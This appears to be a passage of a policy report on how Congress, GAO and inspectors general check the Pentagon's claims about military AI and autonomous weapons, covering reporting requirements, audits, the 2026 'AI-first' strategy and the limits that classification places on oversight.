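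Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, had told a similar story in April. An understaffed team had a report due, and he told them to use GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. According to DefenseScoop (2026), the team returned a week later and called the result "the best report we've written in the past five years". Glassman did not identify the report, and the praise came from the team that wrote it. Nothing public indicates that DOD has used AI for a section 1066 report or a waiver notice.

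Michael argues for automation because mandated reports are repetitive, take a lot of work and have only a handful of readers, according to TechRadar's *‘Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can’*. GAO found that Congress gave DOD 513 new reporting requirements in fiscal 2000 and 1,429 in fiscal 2020, including briefings and one-off requests.

The complaint that there are too many reports is partly right. Officials who spend weeks on a report that nobody reads could be doing something more useful, and a committee that receives hundreds of reports is likely to overlook the important ones. But the total work is modest for a department of about 3.5 million people. If each of the 1,429 requirements took 200 hours, which is more than Michael claimed, the work would occupy about 140 people full time. The burden is heavier for the few specialists who know the answers, especially in an office as depleted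 as DOT&E.

Congress could reasonably drop or merge reports that nobody uses, but that is a poor argument for dropping the yearly list of autonomous weapons. The list may be only a few pages long, and outsiders have no substitute for it.

AI drafting could help the aide if it means that reports arrive on time, but a model may produce a fluent report from incomplete records. If nobody loads the file on the anti-radar drone, the draft will omit its waiver, and the aide won't be able to tell from the text that anything is missing. A model can also get a date or a name wrong, which would make the comparison of lists unreliable. The aide should ask which records went into the draft and which official checked every entry against the signed approvals.

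### What committees can do about a missing or thin report

The easiest step for a member of Congress is to write a letter. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Hegseth requesting a staff briefing on the AI steering committee within 60 days. Basumallik and colleagues think that sustained interest from even one or a few legislators can keep such a body from becoming a formality. But the recipient of a letter does not have to answer. Gallego (2026) was still waiting for a reply a week after writing to Hegseth about Directive 3000.09. He had also sent copies to Michael and to the director of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which made it harder for the offices concerned to say they had not seen the letter.

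Briefings and hearings let legislators ask follow-up questions. Section 1533 requires DOD to brief the defence committees after each major milestone, starting with the creation of the assessment team, which was due by 1 June 2026. At the first briefing, an aide could ask which targeting programs have fewer than 500 users and who will assess them. Hearings are more formal, and the answers usually go on the record. If an official testifies that DOD granted no waivers last year and a later report lists one, the committee can compare the two official statements.

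Congress can also withhold money, as it recently tried with Hegseth's travel budget. Zengerle reports that the fiscal 2026 defence act made only 75% of that budget available until DOD submitted its overdue quarterly reports on execute orders. The act also demanded unedited videos of US strikes on boats in Latin American waters and, according to Deseret News (2025), reports on the lessons of the war in Ukraine. Republicans and Democrats agreed on the language, according to Michigan Public's *Senate passes $901 billion defense bill that pushes Hegseth for boat strike* (2025).

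The threat does not seem to have been enough. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed limiting the travel money to 25% until it received various overdue reports and documents. Defense News (2026) reported that these included the unedited boat-strike footage and an investigation of the February bombing of an Iranian girls' school. Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls’ School Strike* (2026) described the proposal as a sign of frustration in both parties. In the House, Liccardo's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed a similar 25% limit until DOD submitted unredacted investigations of civilian harm.

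Congress could instead withhold money for the weapon itself, since losing travel money embarrasses a secretary but does not stop a weapon. The Congressional Research Service lists restrictions on funds for autonomous weapons among Congress's options. In the first hypothetical case, the committee could propose withholding money for the anti-radar drone until the waiver notice arrived. This would put pressure on the office that wants the drone, but troops might wait longer for a weapon they need because somebody failed to send the notice. Withholding money only for further purchases, and not for drones already in service, would reduce that risk.

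Congress can also change what the reports must contain. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (Omar, 2026), proposed in June 2026 by Ilhan Omar, a Minnesota Democrat, would add a fifth item to the yearly report. DOD would have to assess how it reviews and uses lethal autonomous weapons "in a manner that ensures human command responsibility". MeriTalk reported that the House passed its fiscal 2027 defence bill on 22 July, while the Senate's version was stalled, but it is not clear whether the House adopted Omar's amendment. The amendment covers an important subject that the four lists omit, but it is worded as if DOD already ensures command responsibility and need only explain how. The department could satisfy it with a few paragraphs about its existing policy, which would be harder to check than the names of the weapons it has exempted from senior review.

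A subpoena is the strongest tool for getting a particular document because it legally requires someone to hand over records or testify, though it can be slow. If DOD refuses, the House or Senate can hold an official in contempt, but the Justice Department, which is also part of the executive branch, decides whether to prosecute. A lawsuit can take years. The threat of a subpoena often matters more than the subpoena itself, but the threat is credible only if the committee's majority is willing to issue one.

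That majority will change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress after winning them in November 2026. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. The second yearly list of autonomous weapons is due on 31 December, three days before the new Congress convenes, and the steering committee's report is due by the end of January. The new congressional committee chairs could begin by asking for both yearly lists and every waiver notice so far. Unlike a new law or a limit on funds, these requests would not need the President's signature.

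## What auditors have examined and found

A committee that doubts DOD's reports can ask GAO to examine the records behind them. GAO's audits are the main public evidence at grade 5 on the scale. So far, GAO has mostly examined how DOD manages AI rather than whether a given weapon is lawful.

### How GAO carries out an audit

Congress chooses the subject of these audits. A committee can write an assignment into the report that accompanies a bill, or members can request an audit themselves. Senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis requested GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review of how federal agencies buy AI. For the October 2026 audit, a Senate committee asked GAO in a report to review how DOD was implementing and overseeing its guidance on Responsible AI. Auditors with that assignment look for policies, staff and meetings, and don't test weapons.

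To audit an agency, GAO needs a standard to compare it with, which auditors call a criterion. It can be a law, the agency's own policy or a list of good practices. In 2022 GAO compared DOD's nine AI strategies and plans with the characteristics of a comprehensive strategy. It also compared the coordination between DOD offices with leading practices for collaboration. GAO has its own framework for holding agencies accountable for AI, which covers governance, data, performance and monitoring.

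The auditors' evidence comes from documents, interviews and surveys. For the April 2026 audit, GAO studied 13 AI purchases in depth, four of them by DOD, and analysed 44 contracts and agreements. It could find most of the civilian cases in public inventories, but DOD does not have to publish one, so the auditors went through a classified list of more than 200 AI activities with DOD officials. The list gave them far more information than an outsider could get, although they could not have picked a system missing from it.

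Government auditing standards require enough evidence to provide a "reasonable basis" for the findings, which is less than proof. GAO sends the agency a draft report, and the agency can agree with each recommendation, partly agree or reject it. GAO cannot force an agency to act, but it keeps a recommendation open on its website until it has confirmed that the agency acted on it.

Suppose GAO picked the example munition as a case. The auditors might ask whether the Army has identified the risks of using it and whether anyone will monitor the software after fielding. The Army could answer yes to both and produce the documents, even if the munition mistook one tractor in twenty for a tank. The munition could also have an excellent test record even if its programme office did not know about Responsible AI. Such an audit can show whether DOD followed a procedure, but not whether the weapon or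 its use was lawful.

### The survey of ten AI projects

The October 2026 audit is the most detailed public examination of individual military AI projects. GAO surveyed ten parts of DOD about one project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an article that quotes the audit at length, lists the ten as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, Defense Intelligence Agency, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The projects included automatic target recognition and "agentic" AI, which carries out tasks in several steps with little supervision.

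The main standard was the six Responsible AI tenets in the Deputy Secretary's 2021 memo. They cover governance, troops' trust in the systems they use, how DOD develops and buys AI products, the validation of requirements, cooperation with industry and allies, and the workforce. The tenets are meant to put into practice the five AI Ethical Principles of 2020, under which military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

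The table combines results reported by NPR and by EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

| Answer about the project | Respondents out of ten | What a checker still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The component has set up oversight bodies in guidance, or started to | 9 | Whether those bodies have ever stopped or changed a project |
| The component has taken steps to set up oversight activities in guidance | 7 | What the activities have uncovered |
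| The office has identified operational risks | 6 | Which risks, and whether anyone reduced them |
| Someone will continuously monitor the outputs after deployment | 7 | Who will act if the outputs get worse |
| The respondent does not know whether anyone will monitor them | 3 | Whether another office has a plan |
| No requirements match the Responsible AI tenets | 4 | Whether the project is too new or has ignored the tenets |

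The four offices that had not identified operational risks may well be more worrying than the six that had, although some news reports present the six as the worrying ones. Software that picks out targets always carries some risk in the field, so an office that has found none may not have looked very hard.

The audit's findings on requirements are more troubling. Requirements determine what the supplier builds and what the testers measure. If none of the munition's requirements mentions monitoring, for example, its maker has no contractual reason to record which vehicles it attacked, and nobody can reconstruct its error rate later. Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage. That excuses some gaps, but requirements are among the first things written in a programme.

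Three respondents did not know whether anyone would monitor their system's outputs. Monitoring matters most for software that changes often or moves to new places. A different office may have had the job without the respondents knowing.

Two written answers suggest gaps in the evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, a Marine Corps response said that DOD's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much targeting work is presumably done. An Air Force response complained that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. If the Air Force doesn't know how a model was trained, an auditor can't find out from its files.

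### How far ten answers can go

GAO warns that its sample findings cannot be generalised to the whole department. DOD had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026, and CDAO officials thought the real number was probably higher. Even in a random sample of ten, if three respondents didn't know about monitoring, the 95% confidence interval for the share in the whole department would run from about 7% to 65%. GAO instead asked one set of questions about one project in each of ten components, so even that range would not be a sound estimate.

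A small sample can still disprove a claim about every project. If an official said that every DOD project builds the Responsible AI tenets into its requirements, four counterexamples would show that this was false when GAO asked, but they would not show whether 10% or 70% of the department's projects did so.

The answers were also old by the time Congress read them. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, although EconoTimes notes that the case summaries reflect information up to March 2026. The answers came from officials working on the projects, who had some reason to describe them favourably, so the unfavourable answers are more credible than the favourable ones.

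### The council and the office behind the tenets

In 2022 DOD issued the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which divided the tenets into 64 lines of effort and assigned them to different offices. One of the first that DOD finished was appointing a Responsible AI lead in each component. As of April 2026, CDAO records showed 29 of the 64 as incomplete.

The Responsible AI Working Council, which DOD created in May 2021, is supposed to help components solve such problems together. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which CDAO officials blamed on competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. According to Bot Mutiny, officials from four components told GAO that during the gap they ran into problems the council could have helped with. Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating work under the 2022 plan, and Air Force officials struggled to learn from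 other components while setting up their own oversight. The council has since resumed meeting, but it has no charter that defines its duties or how often it meets, and GAO warned that it could stop meeting again.

The CDAO is also short of staff. A 2023 memo authorised ten Responsible AI posts there, one of them for an AI ethicist. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reported that only three had been filled by February 2026. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during the office's restructuring. Three people cannot examine 378 projects in any depth, but the 2022 plan leaves implementation to the components and gives the CDAO the task of guiding them.

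Like the CDAO, the division both promotes AI and oversees it. Officials told GAO that its task was to speed up AI adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, while streamlining "policy/regulatory barriers". The small team will sometimes have to decide whether a particular test is a safeguard or a barrier.

GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and address the division's staff shortage. DOD agreed with both recommendations in an email. On 22 October a GAO representative told NPR that DOD had not yet carried them out, though only eight days had passed. DOD did not answer when NPR asked for a date.

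The recommendations presumably now fall to the Super Intelligence Office, DOD's name for the CDAO since November. According to the announcement reprinted by Newsroom America, the office is responsible for getting tools to troops "at speed and scale". Experts who spoke to Vincent urged the office to publish more about itself, as the CDAO used to.

### What became of earlier recommendations

DOD has often agreed with GAO's recommendations on AI, but its record of carrying them out is mixed. GAO made seven recommendations in the 2022 audit, and DOD agreed with all of them. GAO has closed six as implemented. The seventh asked DOD to define which offices do what when they collaborate on AI. In August 2026, DOD was still working on the necessary documents and expected to finish by April 2027, five years after the audit.

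GAO closed three of the six recommendations based on DOD's November 2023 AI strategy and guidance on implementing it. It closed another after DOD issued a memo on common terminology. A fifth asked for a plan to bring users onto a shared development platform, the Joint Common Foundation. DOD later abandoned the platform and adopted alternatives, which GAO accepted as meeting the recommendation's intent. These decisions were reasonable, since GAO had asked for plans and guidance and DOD produced them. But the six closures show only that DOD wrote the documents, and a checker would still have to find out whether anyone uses them.

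The remaining closed recommendation concerned the inventory of DOD's AI. In 2022 the inventory left out classified activities, and GAO wanted a high-level plan for completing it. DOD supplied a roadmap after the White House budget office requested one, but its February 2026 count was probably still too low. An incomplete inventory affects every other check, because auditors can't sample systems that aren't on it.

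DOD has made slower progress on buying AI and staffing for it. In 2023 GAO found that DOD had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI and no concrete plan or timeline for writing it, Airforce Technology reported. Another 2023 audit found that DOD had not fully defined or identified its AI workforce. DOD partly agreed with GAO's recommendation to set a timeline for doing so, promised to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 and said it needed more money. By September 2025 it had provided no further information. In its October 2026 audit, GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering DOD to carry out the earlier recommendations on collaboration and the workforce, which suggests that GAO did not expect DOD's agreement to be enough.

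The April 2026 audit found that DOD did not systematically collect lessons from its AI purchases because its policies did not require it to. One office might learn to require access to test data or the right to inspect a model, while another could sign a contract without either. DOD agreed to change its policy. For the example munition, a contract term could determine whether the Army's testers see the training data, so this finding may have more effect on verification than the missing charter.

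### A new meaning for Responsible AI

The standard changed while GAO was doing its work. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed an AI strategy that orders the military to become "AI-first" (Department of War, 2026). A passage headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'" promises to replace "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", rejects models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and sets the rule against usage policies that limit lawful military applications.

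Under the memo, the CDAO had to set benchmarks for model objectivity within 90 days, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment had to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days. The CDAO must also bring all of DOD's existing AI policy into line with the memo.

This does not repeal the old standard. The unclassified memo does not mention the five ethical principles or the six tenets, and Directive 3000.09 still requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the principles. But an auditor now has two versions of Responsible AI, and they can give opposite results. Suppose a supplier's terms forbid using its language model to select targets without human approval. An official applying the 2021 tenets might count that restriction as a safeguard, while one applying the January strategy could find the model unacceptable because of it. DOD could then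 switch to an unrestricted model and report better compliance with Responsible AI without testing either model further.

GAO's survey ended almost five months before the strategy came out, so respondents were answering about the older version of Responsible AI. If GAO repeated the survey in 2027 and all ten respondents said their requirements matched Responsible AI, that would not show progress from four failures to none. A checker should ask for answers to specific questions, such as whether anyone monitors the system, because those answers mean the same thing under either version.

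Auditors can also use standards that DOD does not control. One is GAO's accountability framework, which the Secretary's memos do not change. Another is President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, which directs agencies to ensure that fielded systems are "robust, steerable, controllable" and preserve clear lines of accountability, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). These terms are broad, but DOD would find it awkward to reject them as obstacles.

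The January strategy could also leave auditors unable to hold programmes to some requirements, because it creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The strategy's list of possible "blockers" includes data sharing, contracting, hiring, and "test and evaluation and certification". It deals with Responsible AI separately, although Defense One (2026) described Responsible AI as one of the blockers that the strategy sets out to eliminate. If the board waives a testing rule, a programme that skips the test has complied with policy, and an auditor who finds no test report would need to see the board's decision to tell a waiver from a breach. Congress receives notice only of waivers under Directive 3000.09, so it may never hear of the board's other waivers.

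The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who already supervises the CDAO and helps approve autonomous weapons, also establishes this board. This leaves fewer people inside DOD whose job is to slow something down, although the arrangement is not improper.

### The case for speed

Hegseth mainly argues that military AI is a race. Companies release better models every few months, so troops who wait for long approvals will fight with outdated software against opponents who did not wait. The strategy therefore directs the CDAO to get the latest models to troops within 30 days of public release, and says that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In a January speech at SpaceX, which NPR quoted, he called staffing and committee cycles of "months and years" unacceptable.

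Part of this argument is convincing. Frontier models have improved so quickly that a model approved after a two-year review might be worse and less reliable than one DOD could have had in the first month. Early use with small units can also reveal faults that would not show up in a laboratory.

The assumption that Responsible AI causes the delay is weak. DOD's 2022 plan claimed the opposite, that confidence in AI systems would overcome hesitancy and speed up adoption. Neither side has offered much measurement to support its claim. But a council that did not meet for most of a year and a division with seven empty posts seem unlikely to have held up hundreds of projects.

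A 30-day target also leaves room for checks if testers prepare for them. A month is long enough to run a test set overnight and have somebody outside the programme review the results. Long field trials do not fit, so DOD would need a rule for deciding which updates are too risky for the fast route. The strategy requires measures of deployment speed, use and mission impact, and bases funding decisions mainly on use and impact, but it does not require a measure of how often a system is wrong. A project could do well on the required measures while its error rate rose, unless the mistakes were bad enough to put users off.

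### What the inspector general has examined

DOD's inspector general has a legal right of access to the people and records it needs for oversight. Because the office is part of the department, its work falls between an internal check and an outside audit. Its public work on AI, like GAO's, has dealt mainly with governance.

In November 2024 the DoD Office of Inspector General published an evaluation of how the CDAO governs AI. The evaluators had planned to examine both the CDAO's policies and the AI products it develops and buys. They found the policies so far behind schedule that they left the products out and said they would consider evaluating them separately. The CDAO's charter was due on 1 June 2022 and was still a draft two years later. Officials said the lack of policy caused confusion about the office's role.

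According to GAO, DOD issued the charter in November 2024 and ordered an update in August 2025, when it moved the office. The inspector general's recommendation also covered a companion instruction, and that recommendation was among those the inspector general set out to follow up on in June 2026. Two sets of auditors have spent years asking DOD to write down who is responsible for AI. Until it does, an auditor who finds a fault in the example munition may have trouble establishing who is responsible for it.

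Another evaluation is much more relevant to the software used in Iran. In September 2024 the inspectors general of DoD and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency announced that they would assess how effectively the agency had integrated Maven (DoD Office of Inspector General, *Project Announcement*, 2024). They finished in February 2026, less than a month before Hawkins described Centcom's AI tools as lawful. The report is classified, and the DoD Office of Inspector General offers no redacted version. The report's only recommendation is also classified and remains open (DoW Office of Inspector General, *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven*).

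The public can therefore learn that inspectors found something about Maven that needed fixing, but not whether the problem was, for example, a training course or a tendency to misidentify trucks. The announced aim was to assess effectiveness, so the report might not deal with the law of war. It would be wrong to cite the report as evidence for Hawkins's statement, or the open recommendation as evidence against it.

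The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) covers this recommendation, along with those from a classified 2023 evaluation of language technology at the intelligence agencies and from work on quantum technologies. Defense Daily's *DoD and NSA Inspectors General to Evaluate NSA Use of AI/ML* reported a project closer to checking compliance, in which inspectors would compare the National Security Agency's use of AI in intercepting signals with DOD and intelligence guidance. Neither the results of that comparison nor any evaluation of how DOD applies Directive 3000.09 to autonomous weapons appears to be public.

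In September 2026, Democratic senators asked for an investigation of AI errors in military operations. According to Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*, they feared that DOD had put adoption ahead of governance and that faulty AI-assisted operations may have resulted. A checker would learn more about lawful use from such an investigation than from another review of charters.

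### How independent the inspector general is

President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including DOD's, in his first week back in office, The War Horse reported. In July 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth's chief spokesman called the DOD inspector general's review of Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal a "sham" (Flaherty and Martinez, *Hegseth aide berates 'sham' review by IG office of secretary's Signal chat*, 2025). That September, Hegseth told senior officers that the inspector general process "has been weaponized" (Nextgov, *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about continued inspector general independence*, 2025).

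Hegseth then ordered changes to how the military handles complaints. MeriTalk reported that investigators must assess the credibility of every complaint within seven days and dismiss any they find not credible. One official who supported the change told Reuters that it could free investigators from frivolous complaints (*'Assault on oversight'*, 2025). Senator Tammy Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat, accused Hegseth of trying to shut down investigations.

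These changes do not directly affect planned evaluations like the one on Maven. They could affect an analyst who reports that targeting software keeps mistaking farm trucks for rocket launchers. To judge whether that complaint is credible, an investigator might need strike footage and someone who understands the software, and both could be hard to get within a week.

Platte Moring took office as the Defense Department's inspector general on 22 December 2025, after Senate confirmation (DoD Office of Inspector General, *Platte Moring Assumes the Role of Department of Defense Inspector General*, 2025). Moring had earlier been a deputy general counsel in the Office of the Secretary of Defense (ExecutiveGov, *Platte Moring Sworn In as New DOW Inspector General*). A bill that Senator Duckworth introduced in January would restrict the nomination of current and former political appointees as inspectors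 general (Pecorin, *Democratic senator's bill would prevent political appointees from serving as an IG*, 2026).

Under Moring, the inspector general's office finished the Maven evaluation and opened the follow-up on AI, and there is no public sign that anyone has blocked an AI evaluation. The greater danger may be that an inspector general who expects to be dismissed will choose safer subjects, which would be harder to observe. GAO is better protected because the executive branch doesn't run it or decide what it examines. If both offices could get the records, a committee would do better to rely on GAO for a disputed claim about a weapon.

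### Britain's self-assessment

Britain's written policy on Responsible AI is stronger than that of the United States in one respect, because it requires a yearly statement from every part of the defence ministry. Under the policy, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024), each organisation names a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who submits the statement and backs it with "auditable evidence". The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the first round of statements and lists 17 organisations with such an officer, from the Army to the Oil and Pipeline Agency.

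The officers' job is to make sure their organisation has suitable rules, training and ways to report problems upwards. They don't test or certify AI systems. If Britain bought the example munition, the Army's senior officer might truthfully say that a sound process exists for assessing it, without knowing how it performs among tractors.

The ministry's summary calls the implementation of Responsible AI "formative" and admits to gaps in skills, data management and governance. It also concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity, which is difficult to check. The summary mostly uses phrases such as "several" organisations or "over half" of them, whereas GAO gives figures such as three posts out of ten. An outsider can't tell from "over half" whether the Army is among the organisations that have introduced training in AI ethics.

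All of this is self-reporting by the organisations that develop, buy or use the systems, and the ministry that summarises their statements is also responsible for the results. This counts as internal sign-off, grade 2 on the scale of evidence, even though the summary is public. An AI Ethics Advisory Panel that includes outside critics has met ten times since 2021. It reviews draft policy and some real cases, but its role is to advise.

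Britain's approach still has an advantage over the American one because every organisation must submit a statement every year, whereas GAO reviewed ten projects once, at the request of Congress. If the ministry published the individual statements, outsiders could compare the Army's answers from year to year and notice when a promised improvement was no longer mentioned. Because the statements require auditable evidence, the National Audit Office, which audits government departments for Parliament, should also find records to examine if it decided to check one.

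## Checking claims when the evidence is classified

Auditors can check only the records they are allowed to read, and governments keep much of the evidence on military AI secret. Some of that secrecy protects soldiers, but secrecy can also hide a missing approval or a bad test result.

### What DOD hides and why

DOD would have good reasons to hide several facts about the example munition:

- **Performance limits.** If a public test report showed that the munition misses most tanks parked under farm canopies, an enemy would buy canopies.
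- **Target signatures.** These are the shapes, heat patterns or radar returns that the software looks for. An enemy who knows them can disguise tanks or build decoys.
- **Rules of engagement.** If commanders may not use the munition within 500 metres of a hospital, an enemy who knows this can park tanks beside one.
- **Existence.** An enemy who has never heard of a weapon has no countermeasure ready.

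The first two reasons are especially strong for AI because every munition running the same software has the same weaknesses. A trick that fools one will probably fool them all until the next update.

Facts that are harmless individually can also reveal something harmful when combined. Josh Wallin, a fellow at CNAS, described this "aggregate" effect to Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*. If DOD published the munition's test sites and all were in deserts, an enemy might guess that the munition performs badly in wet farmland.

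The security argument for secrecy is much weaker for procedural facts. Once the public knows that the munition exists, publishing the date three officials approved it wouldn't help an enemy hide tanks from it. The overall rate of wrongful attacks on civilian vehicles is harder to judge. It reveals less than a breakdown by terrain, but a very low rate might suggest that the software doesn't attack anything that looks civilian, which would give an enemy more reason to disguise its military vehicles.

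Information may be marked secret without needing protection. In a memo signed on 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg blamed outdated procedures for "incorrect classifications". According to Lawrence, an Air Force notice in August had described high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. DOD plans to try out AI tools for classifying information within six months of the memo. These tools could help release records sooner, but Wallin warned that they could also misclassify information faster than people do.

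The executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information to conceal a violation of the law or avoid embarrassment. But only people with access to a record can notice that classifying it broke this rule.

### Levels, special access and the need to know

The United States classifies information at three levels, according to the harm that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: "damage" to national security for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret.

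To read classified information, a person must have the right level of clearance and need the information for their work. In a podcast interview, *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, gives the example of a Justice Department lawyer who is cleared for the nuclear secrets in their case but not for a counter-terrorism operation elsewhere. So if an official says that cleared lawyers reviewed the example munition, a checker should ask whether those lawyers had access to its test data.

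A special access programme restricts information further, to people DOD has approved for that programme. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, DOD may not start one until 30 days after the defence committees are notified. The law also provides for yearly reports on each programme's purpose, milestones and costs, but a note in the Code gives 31 December 2021 as the end date for this requirement. An aide should ask whether DOD still sends the reports.

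The Secretary of Defense can leave details out of these reports if including them would harm national security. Those details then go only to the chair and the senior minority member of each defence committee. That is eight people for the four committees, or up to twelve if the two appropriations subcommittees on defence are included.

This power covers only the reports that the same section of the law requires. It does not mention the notices that DOD must send when it waives a senior review. If the example munition were in a special access programme, all four committees should still receive notice of any waiver, although DOD might read the law differently.

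DOD also restricts access through a less strict system called "alternative compensatory control measures". The law provides for separate reports on programmes managed this way, so an aide who asks only about special access programmes could miss them.

### Who can see what

| Who | What they can usually see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| The public | What DOD, Congress or GAO publishes | No access to classified records |
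| Members of the defence committees | Classified reports and briefings | Some details of special access programmes go only to committee leaders |
| Cleared committee staff | Classified reports that they need for their work | They need separate approval for special access programmes |
| GAO | Most DOD records, including classified ones | It cannot compel access to some records |
| Inspector general | Nearly all DOD records | The Secretary can stop work on certain sensitive subjects |
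| Judges | Records relevant to a case before them | The government can resist disclosure, and few cases arise |
| Suppliers | Their own software and training data | They may not learn which targets forces chose or what happened in a strike |

Members of Congress have access to classified information by virtue of their office, so they don't need clearances. Their staff, who usually do most of the reading, do need them. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, Patel (2025) asks whether members and their staff have the expertise to evaluate information about AI systems even when they have access to it.

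Legislators who find a problem in a classified report can press DOD in private, but in public they may be able to say only that they are concerned. If an official replies that the system is lawful, voters can't tell who is right.

GAO's auditors can get security clearances. In 1975 testimony quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, the director of the National Security Agency told senators that GAO auditors had worked inside the agency since 1955. GAO can also sue an agency that withholds a record, with three exceptions. Two of them, according to LegalFix's copy of the law, *§ 716. Availability of information and inspection of records*, cover records of activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, and records that another statute specifically exempts from disclosure to GAO.

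The third exception requires the President or the director of the White House budget office to certify that the record could be withheld under the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions for internal government communications or law enforcement. The official must also certify that disclosure could reasonably be expected to "impair substantially the operations of the Government". According to the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance*, neither official may delegate this decision, and the certification must include a complete explanation.

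Classification by itself is not on that list, so if the Army refused to give GAO a secret test report on the example munition, it could not defeat a lawsuit just because the report was secret. Maven might be harder to examine, because an intelligence agency runs part of it and the President could designate that work as foreign intelligence. An agency's cooperation often matters more than GAO's legal authority. In 2001 GAO told Congress that it had broad authority to evaluate CIA programmes, but that the CIA's level of cooperation limited what GAO could do in practice.

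The Secretary of Defense can also stop the inspector general from pursuing an audit that needs access to sensitive operational plans, intelligence or certain other matters, if the Secretary decides that national security requires it. The inspector general must then tell Congress that the audit was blocked.

### Classified annexes and edited audits

A report can be unclassified without being public. Waiver notices, for example, must be unclassified, but DOD doesn't have to send them to anyone except the defence committees. The law also allows a classified annex "as the Secretary determines necessary", according to the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

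DOD might move some of the required details, such as the example munition's name and the mission, to the annex. The unclassified part could then describe the munition only as "a ground-attack system" needed for "urgent operations". An aide without access to the annex could count the waiver but might not be able to match it to a weapon in the budget.

Outsiders face a similar problem with audits. GAO issued a sensitive version of its 2022 audit of DOD's AI strategies, then a month later published a version without the information DOD considered sensitive. Readers of the public version can follow up on its seven recommendations, but they can't tell how much evidence is missing. The missing information isn't necessarily classified, since agencies also restrict some unclassified information.

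Some of the rules in NSPM-11, President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI, may themselves be secret. The White House promised a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" within 90 days, by 3 September, but there is no public confirmation that it appeared. The 2024 memorandum that NSPM-11 replaced also had a classified annex, but according to the White House, its public text named at least one of the annex's subjects, countering adversaries' use of AI.

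An official who now says a system complies with presidential policy could be relying on the policy's classified annex, which might impose stricter conditions than the public text or permit something the public text seems to discourage. The annex cannot override a statute, so a claim of compliance with a specific law is easier to check than one about "policy".

The memorandum also required DOD and the intelligence agencies to submit standard methods for testing AI by early October, but it called for publishing them only "where appropriate". If those methods stay secret, an official could say that a system passed the standard tests, and outsiders would not know what the tests involved.

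### Refused requests and missing inventories

Anybody can ask DOD for a record under the Freedom of Information Act. DOD normally has 20 working days to respond, though complicated requests often take much longer. The requester can appeal against a refusal and then sue. Several exemptions could apply to the example munition:

- DOD can withhold a test report that is properly classified, and in some cases unclassified technical data with a military use.
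- It can usually withhold the lawyer's opinion as privileged legal advice.
- It can withhold parts of the model card that contain the maker's trade secrets or confidential business information.

DOD may also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists, if the answer itself would reveal a secret. In a lawsuit, a judge can read the disputed records in private, but judges usually give considerable weight to an agency's explanation of how disclosure would harm national security. Unlike the American exemption for classified records, Britain's defence exemption requires officials to weigh the public interest in disclosure against the interest in secrecy.

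A narrow request under the Freedom of Information Act has a better chance, because DOD must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. A journalist could ask for the date of the legal review and the software version it covered instead of the whole opinion. The Act does not apply to Congress, so a journalist who wants the yearly list of autonomous weapons would need to request DOD's copy. If the case reaches court, DOD will often have to list the records it is withholding, which could show that a legal review exists even if nobody outside DOD reads the review.

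Most federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI systems, but DOD is exempt, as GAO noted in a review of generative AI. A DOD inventory would be useful, although in 2023 GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 agency inventories that listed AI uses.

The 2024 presidential memorandum required agencies to inventory "high impact" AI used for national security every year. It also required yearly reports by AI oversight staff, with public versions where practicable. Patel pointed out that agencies did not have to publish the inventories, and proposed unclassified summaries. President Trump's 2026 memorandum rescinded the 2024 one and its associated guidance. It ordered a new governance policy with reporting requirements, but did not itself require an inventory or a public report.

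### When a cleared reader still cannot explain the result

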